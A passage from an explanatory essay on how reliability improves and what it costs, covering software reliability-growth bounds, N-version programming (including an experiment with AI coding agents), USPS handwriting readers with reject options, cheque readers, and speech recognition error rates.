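| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 10 |

The frequent fault is almost certainly gone, and the rare one is almost certainly still there but seldom matters. The fault in between does the most damage. To find the worst case exactly, differentiate λe^(−λt) with respect to λ, which gives (1 − λt)e^(−λt). This is zero when λ = 1/t, where the expected failure rate is 1/(et), with e about 2.718. Even if all N faults in a program were of this worst kind, their combined failure rate could not exceed

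N/(et).

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived this bound in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*. Under the bound, a program that starts with 100 faults will run for an average of at least 27 hours between failures after 1,000 hours of testing, and at least 272 hours after 10,000. Raising the guaranteed reliability tenfold takes ten times as many hours of testing or use.

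A program can fail much less often than the bound allows. If each of the 100 faults caused a failure about once every 100 hours, the program would be nearly perfect after 1,000 hours. Bishop and Bloomfield's later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, obtained a less pessimistic bound by assuming a particular spread of fault rates. Actual costs rise as steeply as the bound suggests only if there is always another batch of rarer faults to find.

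Large programs do seem to have such a supply. In 1984, Adams analysed problem reports from large IBM systems, and Littlewood reproduces the results for nine products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would show up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In the first product listed, the most frequent 0.7% of faults would cause about 42% of failures at the start, and the rarest third would cause less than 1%. With those rates, the survival formula shows that raising exposure from 1,000 months to 10,000 cuts the failure rate by a factor of less than five, so an additional nine in that range requires more than ten times the exposure.

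Littlewood also gives figures for a command and control system during debugging. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. If that pattern continued, a tenfold increase in the time to the next failure would take about 80 times as much testing. Later faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Fixes can also introduce new faults, so Littlewood leaves open whether the failure rate approaches zero or levels off.

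Both laws can hold for the same program. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experimental program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to 0.08% over its first six bugs. In the paper's fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate about fourfold, so each additional nine took the same number of fixes. But each bug took about four times as long to appear as the one before, so each nine took ten times as much testing time as the last.

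That may be what happened at Tesla. Karpathy said a product has to cope with many "pockets of behavior that need patching", which sounds like finding faults one at a time. Each nine could take engineers the same amount of work, even as the miles needed to find the faults rose tenfold. A growing fleet of customers' cars could supply those miles.

Testing also has to resemble actual use. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the example of a small program with two branches of equal length. If 99% of test runs go through one branch but users split evenly between the two, the bound on the failure rate rises 17-fold, so the program can lose more than one nine of reliability even though its code is unchanged. Bishop suspects that something similar happened to a commercial switching system whose reliability dropped suddenly about five weeks into use,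 perhaps as field trials gave way to full operation.

### Deciding how many nines to buy

Whether to buy another nine depends on its value as well as its cost. Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million and loses revenue in proportion to its failed requests. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900. By the same calculation, the next nine is worth $90, so if each cost $500, the firm should buy only the first.

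On a long job, the gain from each additional nine rises and then falls. For the hundred-step job, going from 90% to 99% accuracy per step raises the success rate from practically zero to 37%. The next nine adds 54 percentage points, and the one after that adds only about 9 points. Developers therefore have most reason to add a nine when it sharply raises the success rate of a valuable job.

Google treats its reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A person whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time, so Google would rather spend the effort on new features. Its teams use an error budget, which is the amount of failure the target allows. If the target is to answer 99.999% of requests in a quarter, the budget is 0.001% of requests, and an incident that makes 0.0002% fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers may release new versions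 as long as some budget remains. When failures use it up, releases pause while engineers work on making the system more resilient.

A company can run such a budget when its failures are only an inconvenience, but not when they could kill people. Littlewood gives a typical requirement for aircraft flight control as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour, the aviation standard mentioned earlier. At that rate, an aircraft flying continuously would have a failure about once in 114,000 years. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a much looser requirement of one failure per thousand times it was needed. It has to act only when something else has already gone wrong, so three nines can be enough.

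### Redundancy and shared faults

If outages are independent, redundancy seems to be a cheap way to add nines, at a constant cost per nine. Suppose two services each work 99.9% of the time and either is enough by itself. Both are down only 0.1% × 0.1% of the time, or one part in a million. The second copy raises reliability from three nines to six, and a third would raise it to nine.

Multiplying the failure rates doesn't work if the copies share causes of failure. If one outage in ten takes down both services, both are down at the same time about 0.01% of the time, which is four nines instead of six. A third copy with the same weakness would add almost no reliability. In AI workflows, shared weaknesses include login systems and connections to other software, according to a guest article in VentureBeat.

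Identical copies of a program share all its bugs, so engineers have tried asking separate teams to write different programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. As with voting on a model's answers, this works best if the errors are independent.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

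Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to test whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Programs from both universities shared faults, as did the one by the most experienced real-time programmer. Knight and Leveson conclude that voting may improve reliability less than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless, and they caution that they tested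 only one small application.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They generated 69 programs using five coding tools, many models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

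To find the smallest circle that contains three points, most of the failing programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes too big. Changing the tool or the language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131, so tripling the number of programs added about half a nine of reliability. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on less than one input. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on only 419, so voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program and left the shared ones. Shape of Code points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper to write, but voting among more versions still doesn't correct a mistake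 that most of them make.

### The cost of proof

A system may be as reliable as it needs to be without anyone being able to show it. Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails once every ten billion hours on average. The table shows how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

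| Copies tested at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Butler and Finelli show that extrapolating from the bugs already fixed doesn't shorten testing enough. On the trend they fitted to the experimental program, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Speeding up the tests helps only with systems that receive inputs rarely, and a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second.

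Voting can't provide the proof either. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system runs them once a second. If their failures are independent, the voted system fails about once in 90 million hours. If they aren't, it could fail as often as once in 90 hours. To find out which is true, testers would have to look for joint failures, which can be important even when they are rare. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century and probably never see it happen.

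Butler and Finelli conclude that we must either accept a lower standard or give up on measuring whether a system meets the higher one. *Five Nine Problems* recommends simplifying the problem until a mathematical proof of correctness becomes possible, though writing the proof is usually harder than writing the program. This can work for a library of mathematical functions, but it is much less promising for a routine letter, because nobody can define exactly what makes a letter correct.

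### Which law makes sudden usefulness more likely

The two cost laws imply very different speeds in calendar time, though neither changes how steeply usefulness rises with accuracy. For a long task to go from 10% success to 90%, the error rate has to fall by a factor of 21.9, or 1.34 nines. The table assumes steady spending and two years for the first nine.

| Steps in the task | 10% to 90% success, constant cost | 10% to 90% success, tenfold cost |
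|---|---|---|
| 100 | year 3.3 to year 6 | year 9 to year 190 |
| 1,000 | year 5.3 to year 8 | year 87 to year 1,900 |

If each additional nine takes the same effort, the rise takes 2.7 years for either task. If each nine takes ten times as much effort as the last, total effort has to grow 21.9-fold during the rise, and the change would be too slow to count as a jump. A sudden gain in usefulness is therefore much more likely when the effort per nine is constant.

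Spending need not be steady, though. If total exposure doubles every seven months, the error rate halves every seven months even under the tenfold-cost law, and the rise again takes 31 months. The steady doubling of time horizons that METR measured is therefore compatible with either law, since developers may have had to spend more and more to sustain it. If spending stopped growing, each nine would take as long as the last under the constant-cost law, but ten times as long under the tenfold-cost law.

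Users can supply much of the exposure. *Five Nine Problems* describes a piece of code that failed on one input in 65,536. It passed a code review and some random testing, then failed within an hour of going into service. If a machine is worth using while people check its work, its users can therefore find failures at little cost to the developer. Each fix makes the machine useful to more people, who find more failures. This could speed up progress just after the machine passes its first break-even point. If nobody can use a machine until it is nearly perfect, its developer has to pay for all the testing.

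The need to prove reliability can also turn a gradual improvement into a sudden gain. A firm that hands payments to a machine at the break-even accuracy of 99% saves nothing at first. But if the firm waits for proof of 99% accuracy, and the machine has reached 99.9% by then, the firm saves nine minutes out of ten on every payment from the first day. The wait would be short for payments, because a few hundred trials would be enough to show 99% accuracy. Where the acceptable failure rate is one in many millions, a machine could be good enough for years before anyone had the evidence to rely on it.

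## Reading addresses and cheques: sending doubtful items to people

A machine that reads addresses can be useful long before it is reliable if its confidence scores show which envelopes it is likely to misread. It can sort the envelopes with high scores and pass the rest to a person. Engineers call this a *reject option*, and the share of items the machine passes on is its *reject rate*.

### Where to set the cut-off

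The system estimates the probability that its best answer is right, and accepts that answer only if the probability is above a cut-off. Suppose it reads 1,000 envelopes and estimates a probability of 99.8% for 500 of them, 98% for 200, 90% for 150 and 40% for the last 150, and these estimates are accurate. A clerk can type in an address for 3 cents and never makes a mistake, while correcting a misread address costs 60 cents.

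| The machine decides | Reject rate | Envelopes misread | Errors among those it decides | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 110 | 11% | $66.00 |
| Above 50% confidence | 15% | 20 | 2.4% | $16.50 |
| Above 95% confidence | 30% | 5 | 0.7% | $12.00 |
| Above 99% confidence | 50% | 1 | 0.2% | $15.60 |
| Nothing | 100% | 0 | – | $30.00 |

Using the machine to decide every envelope costs more than twice as much as using the clerk. With a cut-off of 95%, the same machine cuts the clerk's bill by 60%, even though its reading is no more accurate.

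The two costs determine the best cut-off. Letting the machine decide an envelope's address at confidence p costs (1 − p) × 60 cents on average, and rejecting the envelope costs 3 cents, so the machine should decide when p is above 1 − 3/60, or 95%. This is the break-even formula applied to one item at a time. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow also showed, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), that the error rate can be calculated from how the reject rate changes with the cut-off. In the example, lowering the cut-off from 95% to 50% lets in 150 envelopes at 90% confidence, so we can estimate that it adds about 15 errors without checking the envelopes.

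Sending doubtful items to people depends on the confidence scores. If the machine gave every envelope a score of 89%, its average accuracy would be the same as before, but no cut-off would separate the good readings from the bad, and the clerk would have to read every envelope. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an item. The item may be ambiguous, like a 1 that could be a 7, or it may be unlike anything the system was trained on. The second kind is more dangerous because the system can give a wrong reading a high confidence score.

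Sending doubtful items to people also requires enough time for them to respond. A letter can wait for a clerk, but a robotaxi sometimes needs remote help immediately.

### Reading the American mail

The US Postal Service (USPS) has used machines to sort letters with printed addresses since the mid-1960s, according to Srihari and Setlur's *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*. In 1982 it began installing optical readers that read the line with the city, state and ZIP code, then printed a barcode on the envelope so that cheaper machines could do the later sorting. *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003), a USPS history, reports that there were 252 of these readers by the end of 1984. Each handled 24,000 letters an hour, with nearly four times the productivity of the older machines, which needed 17 operators to read and key in ZIP codes. But the new readers couldn't read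 most handwriting.

USPS had clerks in separate offices read the rest. When a machine could not read an address, it sent a picture of the envelope over telephone lines to a clerk, who typed enough of the address to produce a barcode. GAO's *Performing Remote Barcoding In-House Costs More Than Contracting Out* (1995), an audit for Congress, describes the first two test sites, which opened in 1991. Clerks there and at later sites each typed about 750 addresses an hour, at a cost of $27 to $28 per thousand.

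Even the rejected letters therefore became cheaper to handle. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* puts the cost of sorting 1,000 letters at more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. Letters whose addresses a clerk had typed in could then be sorted by machine, at a total cost of roughly $33 per thousand. By 1997, USPS had 55 of these remote encoding centres. At their peak they employed about 32,000 people and processed 24 billion images a year.

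In 1996, USPS began using machines that could read handwritten addresses, starting in Tampa, Florida. The machines had the help of a USPS database of valid addresses, which a reader of ordinary handwriting lacks. This help matters because rejections and errors accumulate across the digits of a ZIP code. Around 1990, researchers tested a neural network on handwritten ZIP code digits, and it had to reject about 9% of them to get its error rate on the rest down to 1%. If the digits of a five-digit code succeed or fail independently, only 62% of codes would have no rejected digit, and about 5% of those would still contain an error.

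The street and house number can help correct some of those errors. Suppose the machine can't tell whether a ZIP code ends in 1 or 7, or whether the house number is 14 or 74. That leaves four possible addresses. If the database lists an Elm Street in only one of the two ZIP areas, and its numbers stop at 50, only one of the four exists. Because the parts of an address constrain one another, reading an extra line can raise the chance of success, whereas in the formula pⁿ each extra item lowers it.

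Some addresses remain ambiguous however well the machine reads them. Srihari and Setlur give the example of 123 Main St in a town that has both a 123 Main St N and a 123 Main St S. USPS planned to test a commercial database that included people's names, so that a letter to John Doe could go to the address where he lived. Other letters failed because part of the address was missing or the contents had slipped out of line with the envelope's window.

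### How fast the clerks' work disappeared

*Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* reports that the machines read under 2% of handwritten addresses in 1997 and about 80% in 2003. Later figures for all mail come from USPS's *Postal Operations* for 2006, *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009) and *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). Definitions vary slightly between sources, so small differences in the figures mean little.

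| Year | Share read by machine | Encoding centres open |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | under 2% of handwritten addresses | 55 |
| 2003 | about 80% of handwritten addresses, over 87% of all | 20 |
| 2006 | over 92% of letters | 12 |
| 2009 | 95% of mail | 5 |
| 2024 | about 99% of addresses | 1 |

The number of images that clerks had to type fell from 24 billion a year to 6 billion by 2003. In 2024 the last centre, in Salt Lake City, received about 2.3 million a day, or roughly 840 million a year. Better machines caused part of this fall, but people were also sending far fewer handwritten letters. USPS gave the centres new work, such as large envelopes, parcels and change-of-address forms, which partly offset the fall.

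Most of the benefit came early, with three quarters of the typing gone by the time the remote readers could handle 90% of addresses. Srihari and Setlur put that share at 35% in 1996 and 90% in 2004. If we count a rejected letter as a failure, going from 90% to 99% reliability took perhaps another decade, since USPS (2015) reported that machines could sort 99% of letters.

USPS's *Letter Recognition Enhancement Program Decision Analysis Report* (2001) argued for an upgrade meant to raise the share of letters read from 85.2% to 93.2%, and estimated how much USPS would save if the upgrade did better or worse than that.

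| Gain in share read | Clerks' hours saved per year | Net benefit over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 points | 2.1 million | $32 million |
| 5 points | 3.1 million | $84 million |
| 8 points | 4.9 million | $183 million |
| 11 points | 6.9 million | $281 million |

Each extra percentage point of letters read by machine is projected to save about 620,000 hours, wherever it falls in the range. The calculation assumes that the saving is proportional to the number of letters read. It divides the number of letters in each point by a typing speed of 605 an hour and assumes that the centres realise 90% of the saving. Proportionality is a reasonable assumption because every letter the machine reads is one fewer for a clerk. An unread envelope takes up only the clerk's time and has no effect on the next envelope, whereas one bad step can ruin a hundred-step job.

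The upgrade had a threshold because some of its cost was fixed. The net benefit rises by about $33 million per point gained, and extending that line downwards suggests that an upgrade gaining less than about 2.4 points would have lost money.

USPS also paid its suppliers for each percentage point they added to the share of letters the machine decided, after testing each improvement on a large sample of real letters. A supplier could have raised that share without improving the machine, by lowering the cut-off so that it decided more letters and got more of them wrong. The planned contract therefore prohibited any rise in the error rate and offered a separate payment for each tenth of a point by which the supplier reduced errors.

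### Closing the centres

Gradual improvement could have produced a sudden change here, because a centre either stays open or closes. It did for the people working at the USPS centre in Glendale, Arizona. In April 2009, USPS announced that the centre would close 13 months later. The 227 career employees would move to other postal jobs, and the 500 part-time temporary workers would get help finding work elsewhere.

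The machines' accuracy did not change sharply at that moment. USPS chose which centres to close based on operating costs, building costs, lease end dates and whether other centres could take over the work. Because the 55 centres shared one pool of images, USPS could close them one at a time as the pool shrank.

Still, the closures were concentrated in the early years. USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001) records that 30 of the 55 centres closed between September 1999 and the end of 2001. Five more closed in 2002, and another 12 closed between then and the end of 2007. The early closures came soon after the machines became able to read handwriting, but USPS also had spare capacity to remove because it had kept all 55 centres open until 1999.

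Closing the encoding centres was unusually easy. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of the Remote Encoding Center Network Consolidation Process* (2008) notes that about 70% of the employees were temporary, a centre's location hardly mattered, USPS had always planned the centres as temporary, and few people resisted the closures. Where staff are permanent or customers depend on a particular office, jobs could be cut much longer after the technology makes them unnecessary, and then all at once.

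Between 1999 and 2007, the number of operators fell by about 81%, from 30,200 to under 6,000, but the network's operating costs fell by only 41%, from $407 million to $240 million. The new kinds of mail may explain some of the gap, and the operator counts are from December, when the centres had the most staff. Either way, estimating the savings from the number of closed buildings would have overstated them.

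The handwriting reader itself is the strongest candidate for a jump. It went from almost useless to reading four in five addresses within about six years. USPS had not predicted this. In 1991 it expected better readers to phase out the typing eventually, but by 1995, a year before the first handwriting readers, it had dropped that expectation and was planning up to 75 centres. By 1999 it was more optimistic. *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999) reports a goal of sorting 80% of hand-addressed mail electronically by 2001.

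The cut-off may account for part of this speed. Suppose the machine rejects everything below 95% confidence. If its confidence on a typical handwritten envelope is 93%, it will reject most of them, but a modest improvement to 97% will lead it to accept most of them. The share read by machine can therefore rise sharply while the underlying ability improves steadily, just as all-or-nothing scores can make a language model's progress look abrupt. The published figures don't separate this effect from a real burst of progress. Spending did surge, with USPS approving six rounds of improvements between March 1996 and June 2000.

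Address reading still isn't fully automated. When the Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994, people expected it to run for ten years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). In April 2024 it celebrated its thirtieth anniversary with more than 730 employees. Replacing the last clerk would require a machine that almost never fails to read an address, and there is little reason to pay for one when clerks can handle the remaining 1% cheaply.

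### Reading cheques

Banks had an explicit threshold for cheque readers in the 1990s. They considered a machine worth buying once it read half of all cheques correctly and made errors on no more than 1%, leaving the other 49% to people. Because it could pass doubtful cheques to people, such a machine could do about half the work, even though getting half the items right would be a poor score on most tests.

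One of the first readers to pass this threshold on a typical mixture of business and personal cheques was used in machines made by NCR, a supplier of banking equipment. It first looked for places where the amount might be, which was hard on business cheques because their layouts varied and cheque numbers and dates look like amounts. It then cut the ink into pieces that might be characters, and a neural network scored each piece as every possible character or as rubbish. Rules excluded any string that couldn't be an amount of money, much as the address database excludes streets that don't exist. Finally, the system calculated its confidence in the best remaining reading and rejected the cheque if that confidence was too low.

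Here are its results on 646 machine-printed business cheques, compared with those of the system it replaced:

| | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| New system | 82% | 17% | 1% |

The improvement cut the share of cheques sent to clerks by 45% and left the error rate unchanged. American banks began using the reader in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

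A bank buying its first reader would go at once from reading no cheques by machine to reading about half of them. Its savings would not necessarily jump too, because they start from zero at the break-even point and grow as the reject rate falls.

A cheque states its amount twice, in figures and in words, so a machine can check one against the other. The NCR reader at first read only the figures, for simplicity and speed. Suppose one program misreads the figures on 5% of cheques and another misreads the words on 10%, independently. Both are right on 85.5% of cheques and both are wrong on 0.5%. If two wrong readings match one time in ten, the programs agree on a wrong amount on only 0.05% of cheques. A bank that accepted a cheque only when the programs agreed could process almost 86% by machine, with about one error in 1,700 accepted cheques, compared with one in 20 for the better program alone.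 The gain would be smaller if bad handwriting tended to make both programs misread the same cheque.

The next big change in American cheque processing came mainly from a new law. Banks had generally needed to send the paper cheque to the bank that would pay it. The Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, which became law in October 2003 and took effect a year later, made a printed copy of a cheque's image legally equivalent to the original. A bank could now send the image electronically and, if the receiving bank wanted paper, have a copy printed near its destination. This made scanning cheques more valuable, even for a bank whose reader had become no more accurate. A surge in the use of cheque images after 2004 is therefore poor evidence that the readers had just passed some critical level of accuracy. For many banks, they had passed it eight years earlier.

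## Speech recognition: word error rates and the spread of voice interfaces

A bank's cheque reader can pass doubtful cheques to a clerk, but people who dictate messages have to find and fix the mistakes themselves. How useful dictation is therefore depends on both the number of errors and how long each one takes to correct.

### Counting wrong words

The usual measure of accuracy is the *word error rate*, the number of substituted, omitted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "please send the report to Maria at noon" and the machine writes "please send me a report to Mario noon". It wrote "a" for "the" and "Mario" for "Maria", left out "at" and added "me". Four errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 50%.

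Word error rate gives every error the same weight, although a wrong article, such as "a" for "the", is harmless and a wrong name can send a report to the wrong person. Apple's *Humanizing WER* describes a test in which podcast transcripts had a word error rate of 9.2%. The rate was 1.4% when annotators counted only errors that changed the meaning, made the text harder to read or misspelled a name.

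A low word error rate can also hide serious errors. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven dictation systems. One of them, Deepgram Nova-3, got 91% of ordinary words right but only 81% of names. Names made up less than 2% of the words, so this gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to the system's word error rate.

Longer commands are less likely to come out perfectly. If each word has the same independent chance of being right, the formula pⁿ gives these shares of fully correct commands:

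| Words right | 5-word command | 10-word command | 20-word command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In practice, errors cluster in the recordings that are hard to hear, so more commands are transcribed perfectly than you would expect from the table. Three of the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested got 30% to 35% of whispered words wrong, mostly because each lost at least half the words in five or six of the sixteen messages.

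A voice assistant can also succeed without getting every word right, because it can ask the user to confirm or repeat something. *Effects of Automated Transcription Quality on Non-native Speakers' Comprehension* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) cites a study of automated travel booking in which callers could generally complete their tasks at word error rates of up to 50%.

### Error rates since the 1990s

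As speech recognisers improved, researchers moved on to harder tests. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes a progression from small-vocabulary commands to newspaper articles read aloud, then broadcast news and telephone conversations. A graph of the best result each year would therefore hide much of the progress unless it showed each test separately.

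The best-known test is Switchboard, a collection of phone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. In 1995, an IBM recogniser got about 43% of the words in such calls wrong. In 2000, a Cambridge University system had an error rate of 19.3% on a fixed set of Switchboard calls that researchers have used since. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that error rates fell much faster after researchers adopted deep neural networks, from 14% to 8.0%, 6.6% and 5.8% within a few years. The paper's own system, built at IBM, reached 5.5%.

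Microsoft achieved the 5.8%, which Xiong and colleagues presented as matching human performance. IBM then measured human performance again and disagreed. Both companies also used CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
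| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft had included the recordings in the normal workload of a commercial transcription service. IBM's transcribers listened to each recording three or four times, and a senior colleague checked their work. The error rate that counts as "human level" therefore depends on how carefully the transcribers work. Saon and colleagues also point out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the systems' training data, which helps explain why the systems did so much better on Switchboard than on CallHome.

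Google reported error rates for its own products, which aren't comparable with those from either test. It announced a fall from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015, and later a fall from 8.5% in July 2016 to 4.9% in May 2017. The slight rise from 8% to 8.5% between the two announcements suggests that Google had changed what it was measuring.

Current systems are very accurate on easy speech. The improvements reported in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) imply an error rate of about 1.2% on clean audiobook recordings. The best system has an error rate of 1.6% on speech addressed to voice assistants, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis updated speech to text benchmark*. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, maintain a ranking that also covers meetings, lectures and company earnings calls. In March 2026, the best average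 error rate in that ranking was 5.4% on short English clips and 7.3% on long recordings.

Background noise still causes many more errors. When Mansoor and colleagues used recordings made with a distant microphone while several other people talked, error rates ranged from 39% to 95%.

### Different speakers, different error rates

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

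Error rates are still much higher for some dialects. All eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested got between 49% and 62% of words wrong in Emirati Arabic, while most stayed below 10% in Mandarin and the European languages. Some of the Arabic errors may only be differences in spelling, because the dialects have no standard spelling and a correct transcript can differ from the reference. *Sada-ASR* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 17% for a system built specifically for Arabic, on six public test sets that include dialects.

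Mansoor and colleagues also compared recordings of 107 people reading the same passage in a normal voice and in a whisper. Here are the results for four of the systems:

| System | Normal voice | Whisper | Speakers with at least 20% errors when whispering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 1.2% | 8.1% | 17 |
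| Zoom Scribe | 0.9% | 25.0% | 45 |

Gemini and Zoom are equally accurate on normal speech, so someone who wants to dictate quietly in a shared office could not tell from an ordinary test how well either handles quiet speech. AssemblyAI's 8.1% error rate is typical of few users, since 17 people had rates of 20% or more and most of the others had far lower ones.

### When dictation beats typing

In June 1997, Dragon Systems released the first general-purpose program for personal computers that let people dictate without pausing between words. Two years later, Karat and colleagues tested the three main commercial dictation systems by having people copy out text. Larson and Mowatt (2003) report in *Speech Error Correction* that people produced 32.5 correct words a minute with a keyboard, 13.6 when new to dictation, and 25.1 after weeks of practice.

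Correcting errors made dictation slow. In Larson and Mowatt's own experiment, beginners dictated at 102 words a minute but produced only about ten a minute once they had corrected the text, though the researchers had deliberately used a poor microphone to cause more errors. Corrections also caused new errors, for instance when the program typed out a spoken command instead of carrying it out. In Karat's study, 32% of corrections fixed problems caused by an earlier correction, so each original error led to about one and a half corrections.

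To see how accuracy and correction time interact, suppose someone dictates at 102 words a minute and types at 32.5. Each word takes 0.59 seconds to dictate, plus the time spent on corrections, and 1.85 seconds to type.

| Words right | Words per minute if a correction takes 20 seconds | If it takes 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 38 |
| 90% | 23 | 55 |
| 95% | 38 | 72 |
| 99% | 76 | 94 |
| 99.9% | 99 | 101 |

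Dictation overtakes typing at about 94% accuracy if each correction takes 20 seconds, but at about 75% if each takes five. A faster way of fixing errors can therefore make dictation worthwhile even if the recogniser doesn't improve. In Larson and Mowatt's study, participants took 1,029 seconds to correct a paragraph when they had to select the wrong words by voice, but only 314 seconds when they clicked on the words and retyped them on an on-screen keyboard.

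Phones also changed how speech compared with typing, because they have small keyboards. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) asked 48 students to copy short phrases on an iPhone, typing some and dictating others to Baidu's speech recogniser. The students could correct the recogniser's mistakes by voice or by keyboard, and most preferred the keyboard.

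| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, words per minute | 52 | 43 |
| Speech with corrections, words per minute | 153 | 123 |
| Characters wrong before correction | 4.4% | 9.9% |

Speech was almost three times as fast in both languages, even though the recogniser made more than twice as many errors in Mandarin. But the conditions were ideal. The students sat in a quiet room and read out phrases of about six words, so they didn't have to think about what to say. In Karat's study, people using speech produced 7.8 words a minute when composing their own text and 13.6 when copying.

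### How accurate a transcript has to be

Reading a transcript differs from dictating because readers can often guess what a wrong word should have been. Munteanu, Penn and colleagues (2006), in *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts*, had people answer questions about recorded lectures. Some had a perfect transcript, some had one with 25% or 45% of the words wrong, and some had none. Their performance and their opinion of the transcript worsened in proportion to the error rate. Munteanu and colleagues concluded that an error rate of 25% or less would be acceptable. Because the decline was steady, 25% is a judgement about what is good enough rather than a point where usefulness jumps.

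Live captions seem to need higher accuracy, since viewers have less time to puzzle over mistakes. Pan and colleagues showed English videos to Chinese students and tested how well they understood them:

| Word error rate of captions | Effect compared with no captions |
|---|---|
| 35% | Worse, in a pilot with six people |
| 20% | Slightly better, but possibly by chance |
| 10% | Clearly better |
| 0% | Better still |

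At a 35% word error rate, half the participants said the captions were distracting enough to hinder understanding. Captions can therefore go from harmful to helpful as accuracy improves, but the benefit starts at zero and grows gradually, just as a firm that switches to a machine at its break-even accuracy saves nothing at first and more as the machine improves. Pan and colleagues found no level of accuracy that was "good enough", because perfect captions still helped more than those with 10% errors.

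The 20% and 35% levels are close to the averages Koenecke and colleagues found for white and Black speakers. If the results carried over to other viewers, the same captioning system could help people follow one speaker and hinder them with another.

Word error rates only loosely predict viewers' opinions of captions. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers rated captions from television and from speech recognisers. Word error rate accounted for about 47% of the variation in ratings for the television captions but only 15% for the automatic ones.

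### When people started using speech

Ruan and colleagues cite a study in which seven of eight new users of early dictation software had given up within six months. Hospitals had more success because someone checked the text. In 2018, Li Zhou and colleagues found that speech recognition software made errors in 7.4% of the words in doctors' dictated notes. Professional transcribers cut the error rate to 0.4%, and it was 0.3% in the notes that doctors signed. The software was useful for producing drafts long before anyone could safely file its output unchecked.

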